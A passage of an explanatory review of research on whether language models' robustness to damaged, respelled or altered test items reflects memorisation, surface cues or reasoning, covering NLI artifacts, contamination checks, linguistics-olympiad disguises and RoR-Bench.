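Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use their results to answer critics who say that language models merely match patterns and don't think. They start from the linguist Adele Goldberg's theory that people learn a language as a large stock of patterns, from fixed idioms to abstract sentence structures. On its own, a pattern such as "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could have countless meanings, but each additional sentence rules some out. The same process lets people read a blurred word once they see it in a sentence.

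They also argue that critics hold models to a standard that people don't meet, since critics tend to equate thinking with following a logical procedure that reliably gives correct answers. Adults who can define an even number often mistake 798 for an odd one. Others agree that every three-sided polygon is a triangle but leave out those with three unequal sides when asked to pick out triangles. On this view, people can do mathematics and science because notation, diagrams and language extend what their pattern matching can handle.

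Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a direct reply to the paper, argues that filling in blanks by statistics isn't thinking, and that the structure the model relies on comes from a prompt a person wrote. The second point is true but doesn't distinguish models from people. Someone who deciphers a water-damaged letter also relies on the structure its writer gave it, and we would still say deciphering it takes intelligence.

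A better reply is that reasoning has to work even when the correct answer is unusual. As Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas themselves point out, a calculator that can add 3 and 5 can also add 5 and 3, because its method doesn't depend on which numbers it gets. Pattern matching favours the familiar, which is a serious weakness when a problem differs from the usual version. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related objection before GPT-4 came out. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, he accepts that giving pattern-matching machines longer sequences of words helps, but says this doesn't give them genuine comprehension, so they remain easy to break.

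The nonsense-word experiments show that models can do more than repeat stored passages. They don't show whether a model can set a familiar pattern aside when the problem calls for something else, because the typical answer is usually correct in these experiments. For example, "cigarette" is a sensible guess for a product with a warning label, and nothing in the task requires the model to reject it.

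Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this more directly. They described invented languages whose rules go against common patterns in ordinary text, then asked models to write in them without giving any examples. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The researchers conclude that models can work from the meaning of an instruction even when it conflicts with familiar word patterns. They don't claim that this amounts to human-like understanding or general reasoning, and they found that familiar patterns still strongly influenced the models' output.

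## Surface cues as a rival explanation

A model can answer a damaged item correctly without recalling it or restoring its text if a surviving word gives away the answer. The best evidence for such shortcuts comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, the premise "A dog is running on a beach" entails "An animal is outdoors", contradicts "The dog is asleep" and is neutral toward "The dog is chasing a ball".

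### How test items leak their labels

The largest collections of these items come from crowd workers, who read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier could not judge what followed from a premise it never saw, but it still chose the right label for 67 percent of SNLI, a collection based on photo captions, and about 53 percent of MultiNLI (usually called MNLI), which covers ten kinds of writing and speech. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 percent.

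The workers had used the quickest ways to write a sentence for each label. The easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the captions were about dogs. For an entailment, workers often replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, such as saying that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing it to provide for her family. The example in the SNLI instructions used some of the same methods, so the workers may have learned them there.

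Gururangan and colleagues also tested three of the strongest models of the time. The best scored 93.4 percent on the SNLI items that the simple classifier had labelled correctly and 72.7 percent on the others. Some of the items the classifier got right may have been easier for other reasons. The 72.7 percent is also far above chance, so the models weren't relying on cues alone.

Cues can also keep accuracy high after heavy damage. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted every noun from MNLI. One hypothesis became "The third was a different from the first two." They trained BERT, an early language model, on other MNLI items, and it scored 84 percent on the intact test and 70 percent without the nouns. It can hardly have recalled the answers, because the test items weren't part of that training. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding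 Models?* (2022) extended the experiment to other tasks and found that accuracy on film-review sentiment stayed very high without nouns. That is less surprising, since words such as "dull" and "charming" remain.

### Eight language models on damaged sentence pairs

Large language models may also do well because they have seen the test items on the web. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) used MNLI and ANLI, a collection from 2020, to compare this explanation with surface cues. ANLI's annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model, so an obvious cue such as "never" was of little use. Both collections have been public for years, but MNLI should contain many more cues.

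The researchers tested eight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, two sizes of OLMo 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Seven answered directly with one word, while Grok reasoned first because it has no other mode. They damaged the problems by removing one class of words, keeping only certain classes, shuffling the words or withholding the premise.

With three labels, a model that guesses at random is right a third of the time. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore measured how much of its above-chance performance a model kept:

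R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) ÷ (accuracy on clean text − chance)

For example, RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on MNLI, scored 87.8 percent on clean text and 72.8 percent without nouns:

R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) ÷ (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 ÷ 54.5 = 72

Sendyka and colleagues divided accuracy on damaged problems by accuracy on clean ones, without subtracting chance. This makes no difference for programs, since a random program practically never works. On MNLI, however, RoBERTa would keep 83 percent of its accuracy by their method, and a model reduced to guessing would still appear to keep 38 percent.

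Damage also biased some models towards a single answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek gave the same label to 87 percent of MNLI items. A model with this bias may still give real contradictions a higher contradiction score than other items, so the researchers subtracted each label's average score before picking the highest. This raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49. They couldn't make the correction for Mistral and Grok, which returned no scores for individual labels.

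The table gives R with all nouns removed. The last two columns are for new items the researchers created for the study.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, without known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (a larger version for ANLI) | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
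| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

The models that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent on MNLI and 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. When the researchers shuffled all the words, the four open-weight models (Qwen, Muse and the two OLMo models) kept 32 to 52 percent on MNLI and at most 18 percent on average across ANLI's three rounds.

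ANLI may depend more on the missing words than MNLI does, so this contrast doesn't prove that the models used shortcuts on MNLI. Removing numbers, for instance, reduced the open-weight models' above-chance performance by 2 to 4 percent on MNLI but by about a third on ANLI.

The results for adverbs are more informative, because part-of-speech taggers class "not" and "never" as adverbs. On MNLI, the open-weight models kept 30 to 38 percent with only nouns and verbs left, and 49 to 59 percent when adverbs were left in too. On ANLI, including adverbs raised the range only from 8 to 23 percent to 9 to 28 percent. Negation also affects the meaning of a sentence, but such a large gain on MNLI alone suggests that the negation words were also cues to the label. However, the models were so close to chance on ANLI that a few extra words may not have been enough to help.

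### Looking for signs of memorisation

In the first of three checks for contamination, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each item and asked Qwen to supply it. Qwen was right 43 to 70 percent of the time on sentence pairs, but it could copy most of the words from the other sentence instead of remembering them. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, its accuracy fell to 29 percent on MNLI and 27 to 34 percent on ANLI.

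They also used Min-K%++, which looks at the least probable words in a text. A model should assign very low probability to few words in a text it has trained on. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI, whose premises come from Wikipedia, were the most familiar to OLMo 3 32B. Qwen showed no such pattern.

Finally, they searched the public training data of the older OLMo 2 for 13-word stretches from the items. They found the premises of 21 percent of MNLI items and just over 70 percent of items from the first two rounds of ANLI. They found only 1 to 4 percent of the long hypotheses from either benchmark. ANLI looked at least as familiar to the models as MNLI, yet the models kept far less of their performance on it.

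Exposure didn't predict robustness within each collection either. The researchers compared items whose premises were in the training data with the rest, across four models and several kinds of damage. The exposed items did 0.8 points worse on average, whereas memorisation should have made them do better. In seven of the 80 comparisons, the 95 percent interval excluded zero, but about four would do so by chance, and the seven didn't all favour the same group.

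This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a premise copied from Wikipedia is only part of a test item. To recall an answer, a model would need to have seen the hypothesis and its label, and too few hypotheses appeared in the training data for the researchers to test whether seeing them matters. Their scarcity suggests that the two OLMo models, which kept the most performance on MNLI of the language models, hadn't memorised much of it. But the search would have missed reworded copies and anything added in later training.

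A model may learn such shortcuts from a benchmark's training examples. The 7-billion-weight OLMo model scored 89 percent on clean MNLI, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4o, although the study did not train it on MNLI. Its earlier training may have included MNLI's training examples, which appear in some collections for instruction training. It could have learned from them that "never" suggests a contradiction. Familiarity with the benchmark's style would then have inflated its score, even if no test items had leaked.

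### New items with and without the cues

The strongest evidence in the study comes from 368 new items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write hypotheses for them. For 168 items, the models followed MNLI's instructions and examples. For another 148, they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items instead pair sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended one.

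When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the items without known cues (37 to 57 percent). The order reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, which removed "no", "not" and "never". The seven models tested this way kept 42 to 59 percent on the MNLI-style items and 62 to 74 percent on the others.

Recall can't explain either result, since there was nothing to recall. Each model also kept more of its score on the new MNLI-style items than on MNLI, so memory of the real test isn't needed to explain the MNLI results. The comparison is imperfect because the new items were easier, with scores of 93 to 100 percent on undamaged text.

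The known cues are only part of the explanation. DeepSeek kept 53 percent on the MNLI-style items and nearly as much, 49 percent, on those without the cues. Hypotheses written by a model may contain cues of their own, as *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found using classifiers trained on such hypotheses alone. The surviving words may also carry enough meaning to justify an answer. If something rose in the premise and fell in the hypothesis, a reader can suspect a contradiction without knowing what that thing was.

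The results for individual MNLI items are mixed too. When nouns were missing, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on items that a simple classifier could label from the hypothesis than on the rest, while GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more. On the new MNLI-style items, all eight models lost 11 to 28 points less on items with such cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't settle why the hosted models used the cues on new items but apparently not on MNLI, and don't rule out that those models had memorised some of MNLI.

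Grok, the only reasoning model, did not follow the general pattern. It kept almost as much on ANLI (38 percent) as on MNLI (43 percent). Reasoning may help a model rely less on cues, but the evidence is weak. Grok answered only 400 items per task, so its R on MNLI could easily be off by ten points. Its results also weren't corrected for answer bias, a correction that more than doubled DeepSeek's figure on MNLI. Mistral, the other model without the correction, had the next smallest gap. Like the other models, Grok did better on the new items with the cues than without them.

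Models can also do well on damaged text by using knowledge from training instead of the text itself. The researchers tested this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions paired with evidence passages. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better on recent tests than always giving the more common answer, so the wording contained no useful cue. Without the passages, five models still kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance on the yes-or-no questions. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the items and attributed the result to biomedical knowledge.

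### Sentence patterns that trigger an answer

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) argue that the grammatical pattern of a sentence, as well as its words, can trigger an answer. In their example, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" copies the grammar of "Where is Paris located?" but is nonsense, and a model still answered "France".

They tested the idea by training OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or who wrote a book. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. A place, for instance, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The wording was deliberately vague, so that it wouldn't reveal what kind of fact the sentence was about. The researchers then altered the sentences and also tried each fact in a pattern that belonged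 to another kind. These are the accuracies of the three instruction-trained models:

| Version of the sentence | In its own pattern | In another fact's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Random words, same grammar | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase, different grammar | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

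The example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" corresponds to the row for random words, and the results there don't support it. Accuracy on these disfluent prompts was low, and the trained pattern gave no advantage over another one. The versions without instruction training did no better, scoring from 0.07 to 0.28. Zewe overstates these figures in MIT News by reporting that models "often still responded with the correct answer" even to complete nonsense. A simpler explanation for the answer "France" is that the prompt still contained "Paris".

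The high scores with antonyms may not be better evidence that the models ignored meaning, because replacing words with antonyms can leave a sentence's meaning roughly intact. In the printed example, a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. "Lack" and "detachment" cancel out, so the sentence still roughly says that the place and its country belong together.

The models did worse when a fact appeared in another pattern, which shows that they had learned to use the patterns. The wording was so vague that little else indicated what kind of answer was expected. One prompt read "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", and the model completed it with "province" instead of the expected "Spain". In training, that pattern had always been followed by the type of thing the subject was, so "province" was a sensible answer.

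Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using sentiment and inference tasks from a public collection for instruction training. With synonyms in the instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on sentiment was 0.69 for in-domain prompts and 0.36 for cross-domain ones. But they had classed prompts as in-domain if the model answered correctly with the original wording and cross-domain if it did not, so lower accuracy on the cross-domain prompts was likely whether or not grammar played a part. Of the models tested, only OLMo 2 7B was known to have trained on that collection.

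Nonsense instructions affected GPT-4o less than one might expect, and it scored 0.89 on the in-domain inference prompts. The sentences to be judged were presumably still legible, so the model could work out what to do with them.

### Answers given away by the options

The options in multiple-choice tests contain their own cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model to pick answers from the options without seeing the question. It scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 23 percent without that training and 10 percent for chance among ten options. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, it scored 83 percent. A model won't necessarily rely on these cues when it can see the question.

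Answering from the options alone isn't always a shortcut either. Suppose the options are a soda can, motor oil, medicine and Styrofoam plates. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) use this example in *BenchMarker* to explain a test that distinguishes the two reasons. They have models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If the answer is right but the guessed question is wrong, they count the item as having a shortcut.

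Reasoning models seem to be quite good at working out a missing question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning of three models on ARC, a set of school science questions. When a model tried to infer the missing question and got the answer right, its version matched the real one in meaning 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it got the answer wrong. This is reconstruction, as with the GSM8K problems whose missing question was obvious from the facts, although the researchers can't rule out that some questions had leaked.

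Test format greatly affects scores. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models medical exam questions with and without the options, and average accuracy was 82.3 percent with them and 50.9 percent without. Cues don't explain all of that drop, because options also rule out reasonable answers that the examiner didn't have in mind, and some exam questions make little sense without them. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to wider performance only if the models reasoned before they saw the options.

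Familiarity may matter more when a model has to produce the answer itself. Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the models to reconstruct each question from its options, and the best could do this for about a quarter of the questions. With the options shown, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. Without the options, the gap was 14.5 points. This fits the idea that a model has fewer ways to succeed without prior knowledge when it can't pick from a list, but it doesn't prove recall, because easy questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

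### Guessing a label and writing a program

These findings make robustness much weaker evidence of memorisation on tests with a few fixed answers. A blind guess on MNLI is right a third of the time, and a cue that rules out one label raises this to a half. A model that uses such cues could keep much of its score on ruined text without having seen any of the items in training.

A working program is much harder to guess than a label. No default answer will pass the worked examples for "Reverse Integer". A word like "never" can lead straight to the label "contradiction", but "32-bit integ" can lead to a digit-reversing program only if the model associates that phrase with the exercise. On a task like this, a successful cue therefore works mostly by helping the model recall something it already knows. Some cues are more general. A logarithmic time limit, for example, suggests a search that keeps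 halving the data, but a model would still need to know what to search for and what to return.

Results on new items support the same conclusion. On inference, the models stayed robust on new items written in the old style, as the shortcut explanation predicts. On LeetCode, they lost accuracy much faster on new exercises than on old ones from the same site. Shortcuts could be the main reason for this difference only if the old exercises contained much stronger cues than the new ones. Ten years of changes in how people write exercises could have had that effect, but recall is the more likely explanation.

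The MATH results are harder to interpret, because an answer such as "1" or "even" is much easier to guess than a program. Researchers could estimate how often the Cambridge models guessed correctly by giving them equally damaged text from a different problem and counting how often they produced the original problem's answer. They could then subtract that rate, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract chance, to see how many successes at high noise rates remain.

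## Disguised and altered versions of known problems

Noise makes a problem harder to read but doesn't change its answer. Some researchers have changed known problems while keeping the text fully legible. They may disguise a problem so that a model is unlikely to recognise it but can still solve it. Or they may keep the problem's familiar appearance but change the correct answer, so that a model goes wrong if it recognises the problem and misses the change.

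### Old puzzles in a new spelling

In a linguistics olympiad, school students get a few phrases in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and must work out enough grammar to translate more. The puzzles need no outside knowledge, but a model may have seen the language or the puzzle itself in training. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage by respelling the languages in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad.

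The researchers swapped letters within each language and applied the same swap throughout a puzzle. A random swap could destroy the pattern that students are supposed to find. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü and -sız after a or ı. The researchers therefore moved these vowels only as pairs. If e and i become o and u, and o and u become ö and ü, then *evsiz* (homeless) turns into *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* (without salt) into *tüzsüz*. The ending still depends on the vowel before it, so a student could discover the rule in the same way. The consonants also change, under separate rules.

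Specialists wrote separate respelling rules for each puzzle. They kept loanwords that a solver might need, such as the Taa word *bòkòsè*, which many students had guessed meant "box". They also replaced the name of each language with "Language X". The benchmark has up to six respellings per puzzle and 6,995 sub-questions in total, including the 1,005 originals.

The best models scored about 59 percent on the original puzzles and 48 percent on the disguised ones. GPT-5 did best on the disguised puzzles, scoring 81 percent on the easiest level and less than 31 percent on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44 percent on the disguised puzzles with its reasoning mode on and 30 percent with it off. Khouja and colleagues conclude that models often rely on what they know about a language instead of reasoning from the examples.

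Much of the drop seems to come from models no longer being able to use their knowledge of the language, which is different from remembering the puzzle. The largest drops were in puzzles about widely spoken languages, at 59 points for Japanese and Finnish and 57 for Italian. GPT-4o could answer a few of the original questions, such as translating "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, even after the researchers had removed the examples needed to solve them.

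The researchers also had access to five puzzles from 2025 before they appeared online, so no model could have memorised them. When these puzzles were disguised, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score still fell from 25 to 15 percent, GPT-4o's from 16 to 9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 25 to 20 and o3-mini's from 10 to 8. Five puzzles is a very small sample, but the drops are about as large as on the published ones. How much a model's score drops under this disguise is therefore a poor measure of how many puzzles it has memorised.

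### Whether the disguise makes a puzzle harder

The respelling doesn't change the steps of the solution, but it may make them harder to carry out. Khouja and colleagues tested this on 172 people who spoke only English and had a university degree. Each person got one of six easy puzzles, in either the original or the disguised spelling. The average score was 21.7 percent on the originals and 16.0 percent on the disguised versions.

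These people did not know the languages, so the 5.7-point difference should reflect only the difficulty added by the disguise. The drop is small in points but is a quarter of their score, while the best models lost about a fifth of theirs on the full benchmark. The estimate is also very uncertain. Based on the standard error in the paper's regression, the true effect on people could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. People scored slightly higher on the disguised versions of two of the six puzzles.

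The paper gives two averages for the models' results on the same six puzzles. One falls from 45 to 37 percent and the other from 28 to 15 percent. They probably differ because they cover different sets of models. According to Khouja and colleagues, the reasoning models lost about as much as the people did. The difficulty of reading an unfamiliar spelling may explain most of those models' drop on easy puzzles, but it can hardly explain a loss of 59 points in Japanese.

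Models also have a difficulty with respelled text that people don't, because they read text as tokens. The software that divides words into tokens is built around ordinary spelling, so it breaks a respelled word into unfamiliar pieces. The researchers tried to rule this out with Aya 23, a multilingual model that scored 8.7 percent on the original problems and 5.0 percent on the disguised versions. It scored 5.3 and 3.5 percent when made to read one character at a time, and 5.1 and 4.5 percent with dashes between the letters. Because separating the letters didn't raise the scores, the researchers take this as evidence that tokens aren't the sole cause.

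The gap between original and disguised puzzles shrank from 3.7 points to 1.8 and 0.6, as one would expect if familiar tokens had been part of the original puzzles' advantage. The scores are too low to settle whether they were.

### Linguistics puzzles and the models of 2026

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 model's scores on both original and disguised versions of the same problems. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) reports three newer models' scores on the original versions of 53 puzzles from the same olympiad. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73 percent, GPT-5.4 43 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 31 percent, counting unanswered puzzles as zero. The human average was 48 percent.

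Majmudar and Filatova then deleted one example from each puzzle, choosing the one that the most questions depended on. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, this removed the only occurrence of *hoti*, meaning "is", though a model that knows some Pali can supply the word without having seen the puzzle. Scores fell by only two to seven points, partly because most questions in a puzzle didn't need the missing example. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini's score rose from 70 to 90 percent after the deletion. They mention recall as one possible reason, but they ran each version only once, so the rise could also be due to chance.

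*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence by testing models on previously unpublished problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The olympiad's jury marked the answers of selected systems by the rules it uses for students, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. Some models may have known something about the languages, but Sánchez and colleagues found that this didn't help significantly. A model that can solve new problems this well has much less need to recognise an old one, so disguising a puzzle may lower current models' scores less than it lowered GPT-5's.

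### Two look-alikes of the median exercise

The Cambridge researchers' two look-alikes resemble the median exercise but set a different task. All five models failed the first, which was to write code to "return the medians of the two arrays". For [1, 2] and [3, 4], the program should return 1.5 and 3.5, whereas the answer to the original exercise is 2.5.

In that sentence, the only sign that the task calls for two answers is the s in "medians". The word "sorted" is also missing, but a reader could easily take this for an oversight, because the printed task has other mistakes besides the unfinished sentence about running time. It has two different upper limits for n, and nums[2] must be a mistake for nums2. A careful programmer would probably ask what the writer meant. The models still gave the wrong answer to the question as written, but a version without the mistakes would have better tested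 whether they read it.

In the second look-alike, the solver must "identify which of two arrays has more elements". All five models solved the clean version, but none found the real question in the garbled one, and three mistook it for the median exercise. Sendyka and colleagues take this to disprove the error-correction explanation. They report similar outcomes with other questions but give no details.

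They print neither the garbled text nor the noise rate, so no one can check whether the real question was still there. If they used typos at the rate that produced the garbled median exercise, only "of", "two" and "has" would stay intact in the sentence that asks the question, because the typing-error tool leaves the shortest words unchanged. The phrase "m and n", the formula with the logarithm and the limits on m and n would also survive, but all of these appear in the median exercise. A reader with only those fragments should choose the famous exercise, as in the earlier calculation where a strong prior outweighed weak evidence.

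The result is evidence against one kind of error correction, in which the models use the keyboard layout to decode garbled words. A reader could decode "elements" this way, just as with `k$rJQH` and "median", so models that did this should have found the real question. Their failure suggests that they mostly worked from the intact text and filled in the rest with something familiar. If so, they probably did the same with the original median exercise and happened to be right.

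A better test would garble everything except "which of two arrays has more elements". If the models still returned a median, they would be ignoring clear evidence.

### School problems with one condition changed

Suppose a boat that travels at 15 kilometres per hour in still water sails downstream for 8 hours with a current of 3 kilometres per hour. It covers 144 kilometres at 18 kilometres per hour and returns at 12 kilometres per hour, so the return trip takes 12 hours. If the boat drifts downstream instead of sailing, it covers only 24 kilometres, and the return trip takes 2 hours. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered 12 hours for this version too.

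In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented RoR-Bench, a collection of 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese. Annotators took simple puzzles from the internet and changed as few words as possible while making each puzzle require a completely different solution. In one pair, the solver must work out when two cars will meet if they leave cities 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

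The researchers ran every problem five times on each model. They also repeated the test with an instruction that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the best-known models:

| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with instruction | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
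| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 68.5 | 27.9 |

Without the instruction, scores dropped by 52 points on average, and every model lost more than 60 percent of its original score. Reasoning models did better than the others on the original problems but hardly any better on the altered ones. On 57 pairs of image questions, many of them about famous optical illusions, o1's score fell from 90 to 19 percent. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to name the illusion in their answers. This helped them with the original image but misled them when the question was different.

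Of the altered text problems, 32 have no solution, and models almost always invented one. But leaving those problems out would raise o1's score on the altered problems only from 30 to 34 percent.

Yan and colleagues describe the models as reciting solutions seen in training. But in the boat problem, o1 did all the arithmetic with the numbers it was given, so it wasn't repeating a stored answer. It applied the usual method for boats and currents, which it could have learned from hundreds of similar exercises without storing any one of them. On this reading, "still water" and "downstream" prompt the model to use that method, and it overlooks the word that makes the method wrong.

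RoR-Bench also has no pairs built from new puzzles, which would show whether the familiarity of the original matters. AlgoBench's programming problems allow a rough comparison. GPT-4o's score fell by 38 points on altered problems from 2020 and by 23 points on altered problems from 2024. Familiarity may explain the difference, but the alterations made even the later problems much harder.

### Typo correction as a defence

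A model might treat "drifts" as a mistake for "sails" and correct it. This would often be helpful, because people who ask about boats and currents usually want the standard problem. Yan and colleagues added the instruction about literal meaning to test this explanation. If models were deliberately correcting mistakes, they should have stopped once they were told there were none.

The instruction improved most models' scores, but only slightly. o1 recovered 11 of the 56 points it had lost, and DeepSeek-R1 recovered 4 of 64. The instruction also made some models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems nearly halved, and in one answer it declined to judge whether a coin game was fair because the problem didn't define "fair". When the researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example, o1 still reached only 49 percent on the altered problems.

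Deliberate correction therefore explains only part of the drop. A model may also lean towards the familiar version without considering the other one, and an instruction can't easily correct that kind of error. In the boat problem, o1 gave the wrong answer when the text used "drifting" alone or "floating" alone, but it noticed the difference when both words appeared together. Apparently only the two words together were enough evidence against the standard problem. This is a single example, but it looks more like a prior that is too strong than an inability to understand the words.

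GPT-4o, which marked the answers, had the same tendency. Yan and colleagues had to instruct it not to question the reference answers, because otherwise it would criticize the altered problem instead of the model's solution. At least when marking, GPT-4o did detect something unusual, which it treated as an error in the problem.

The study gives no human scores, although people fall for trick questions too. All of its models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better, but the tendency hasn't disappeared. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 50 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, both more than any earlier model tested. Adding a switch and a gate made both do considerably worse, and the paper explains that they applied a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object. Solving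 a maze is quite different from reading a school problem, so these results are weak evidence of how either model would do on RoR-Bench.

### Irrelevant details that turned out to matter

The best-known study of altered problems is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and fell when the numbers changed. When they added a detail that was supposed to be irrelevant, accuracy dropped by up to 65 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, and people still cite the result as if it applied to current models.

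In March 2026, other researchers reran the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with the added details, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, 945 of which were usable. At first the scores fell about as much as in the original study. But many of the added details weren't clearly irrelevant. In one basketball problem, for instance, the added detail was that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, so a sensible reader would change the total.

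GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 details to be truly irrelevant. One was a remark that four of the boys in a group had sisters there. On the problems with those details, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The result was the same when a Claude model did the sorting, although it kept about three times as many problems.

The rerun also tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared, and the drop vanished for that model too, so the improvement came from cleaner problems, not newer models. The original study may have had the same flaw, but this is hard to confirm while its problems remain unpublished. Using a model to sort the problems also has a weakness, because the details it judges clearly irrelevant will tend to be those that models find easy to ignore. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected a clause about how much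 some bags had held last season, though most people would probably disregard it. The 117 problems are also too few to rule out a small drop, though they do rule out one of 30 points.

RoR-Bench needs a similar check. In one of its problems, four people must cross a river within 17 minutes using one swimming ring that two can share. Alone, they take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes, and a pair takes as long as its slower member. In the classic solution, someone keeps bringing the ring back, and the group takes exactly 17 minutes. The altered version adds that the three fastest can swim without the ring. According to the reference answer, the two slowest should share the ring while the others swim, which takes 10 minutes. The classic plan still meets the 17-minute limit, so o1 answered correctly when it gave that plan, but Yan and colleagues write that it was tricked.

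Their other printed examples are sounder. The drifting boat problem has only one sensible answer, and so does the two-car problem in the original Chinese. In English, "travel in opposite directions" can also describe cars that are approaching each other, a reading that appeared in GPT-4.5's output when the researchers tried a translation. Flawed problems would have to make up more than half of the collection to produce the average drop of 52 points on their own.

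## How models repair damaged input internally

If a model's weights are public, researchers can look for signs of recall and reconstruction in what happens between the prompt and the answer.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and every layer adds to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while neurons work on one token at a time. The last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the next word.

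Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict something such as whether the model will answer correctly from its hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the states contain that information, although the model may not use it. Activation patching tests what the model uses. Researchers run the model on a clean text and a damaged one, copy some states from the clean run into the damaged run, and measure how the output changes.

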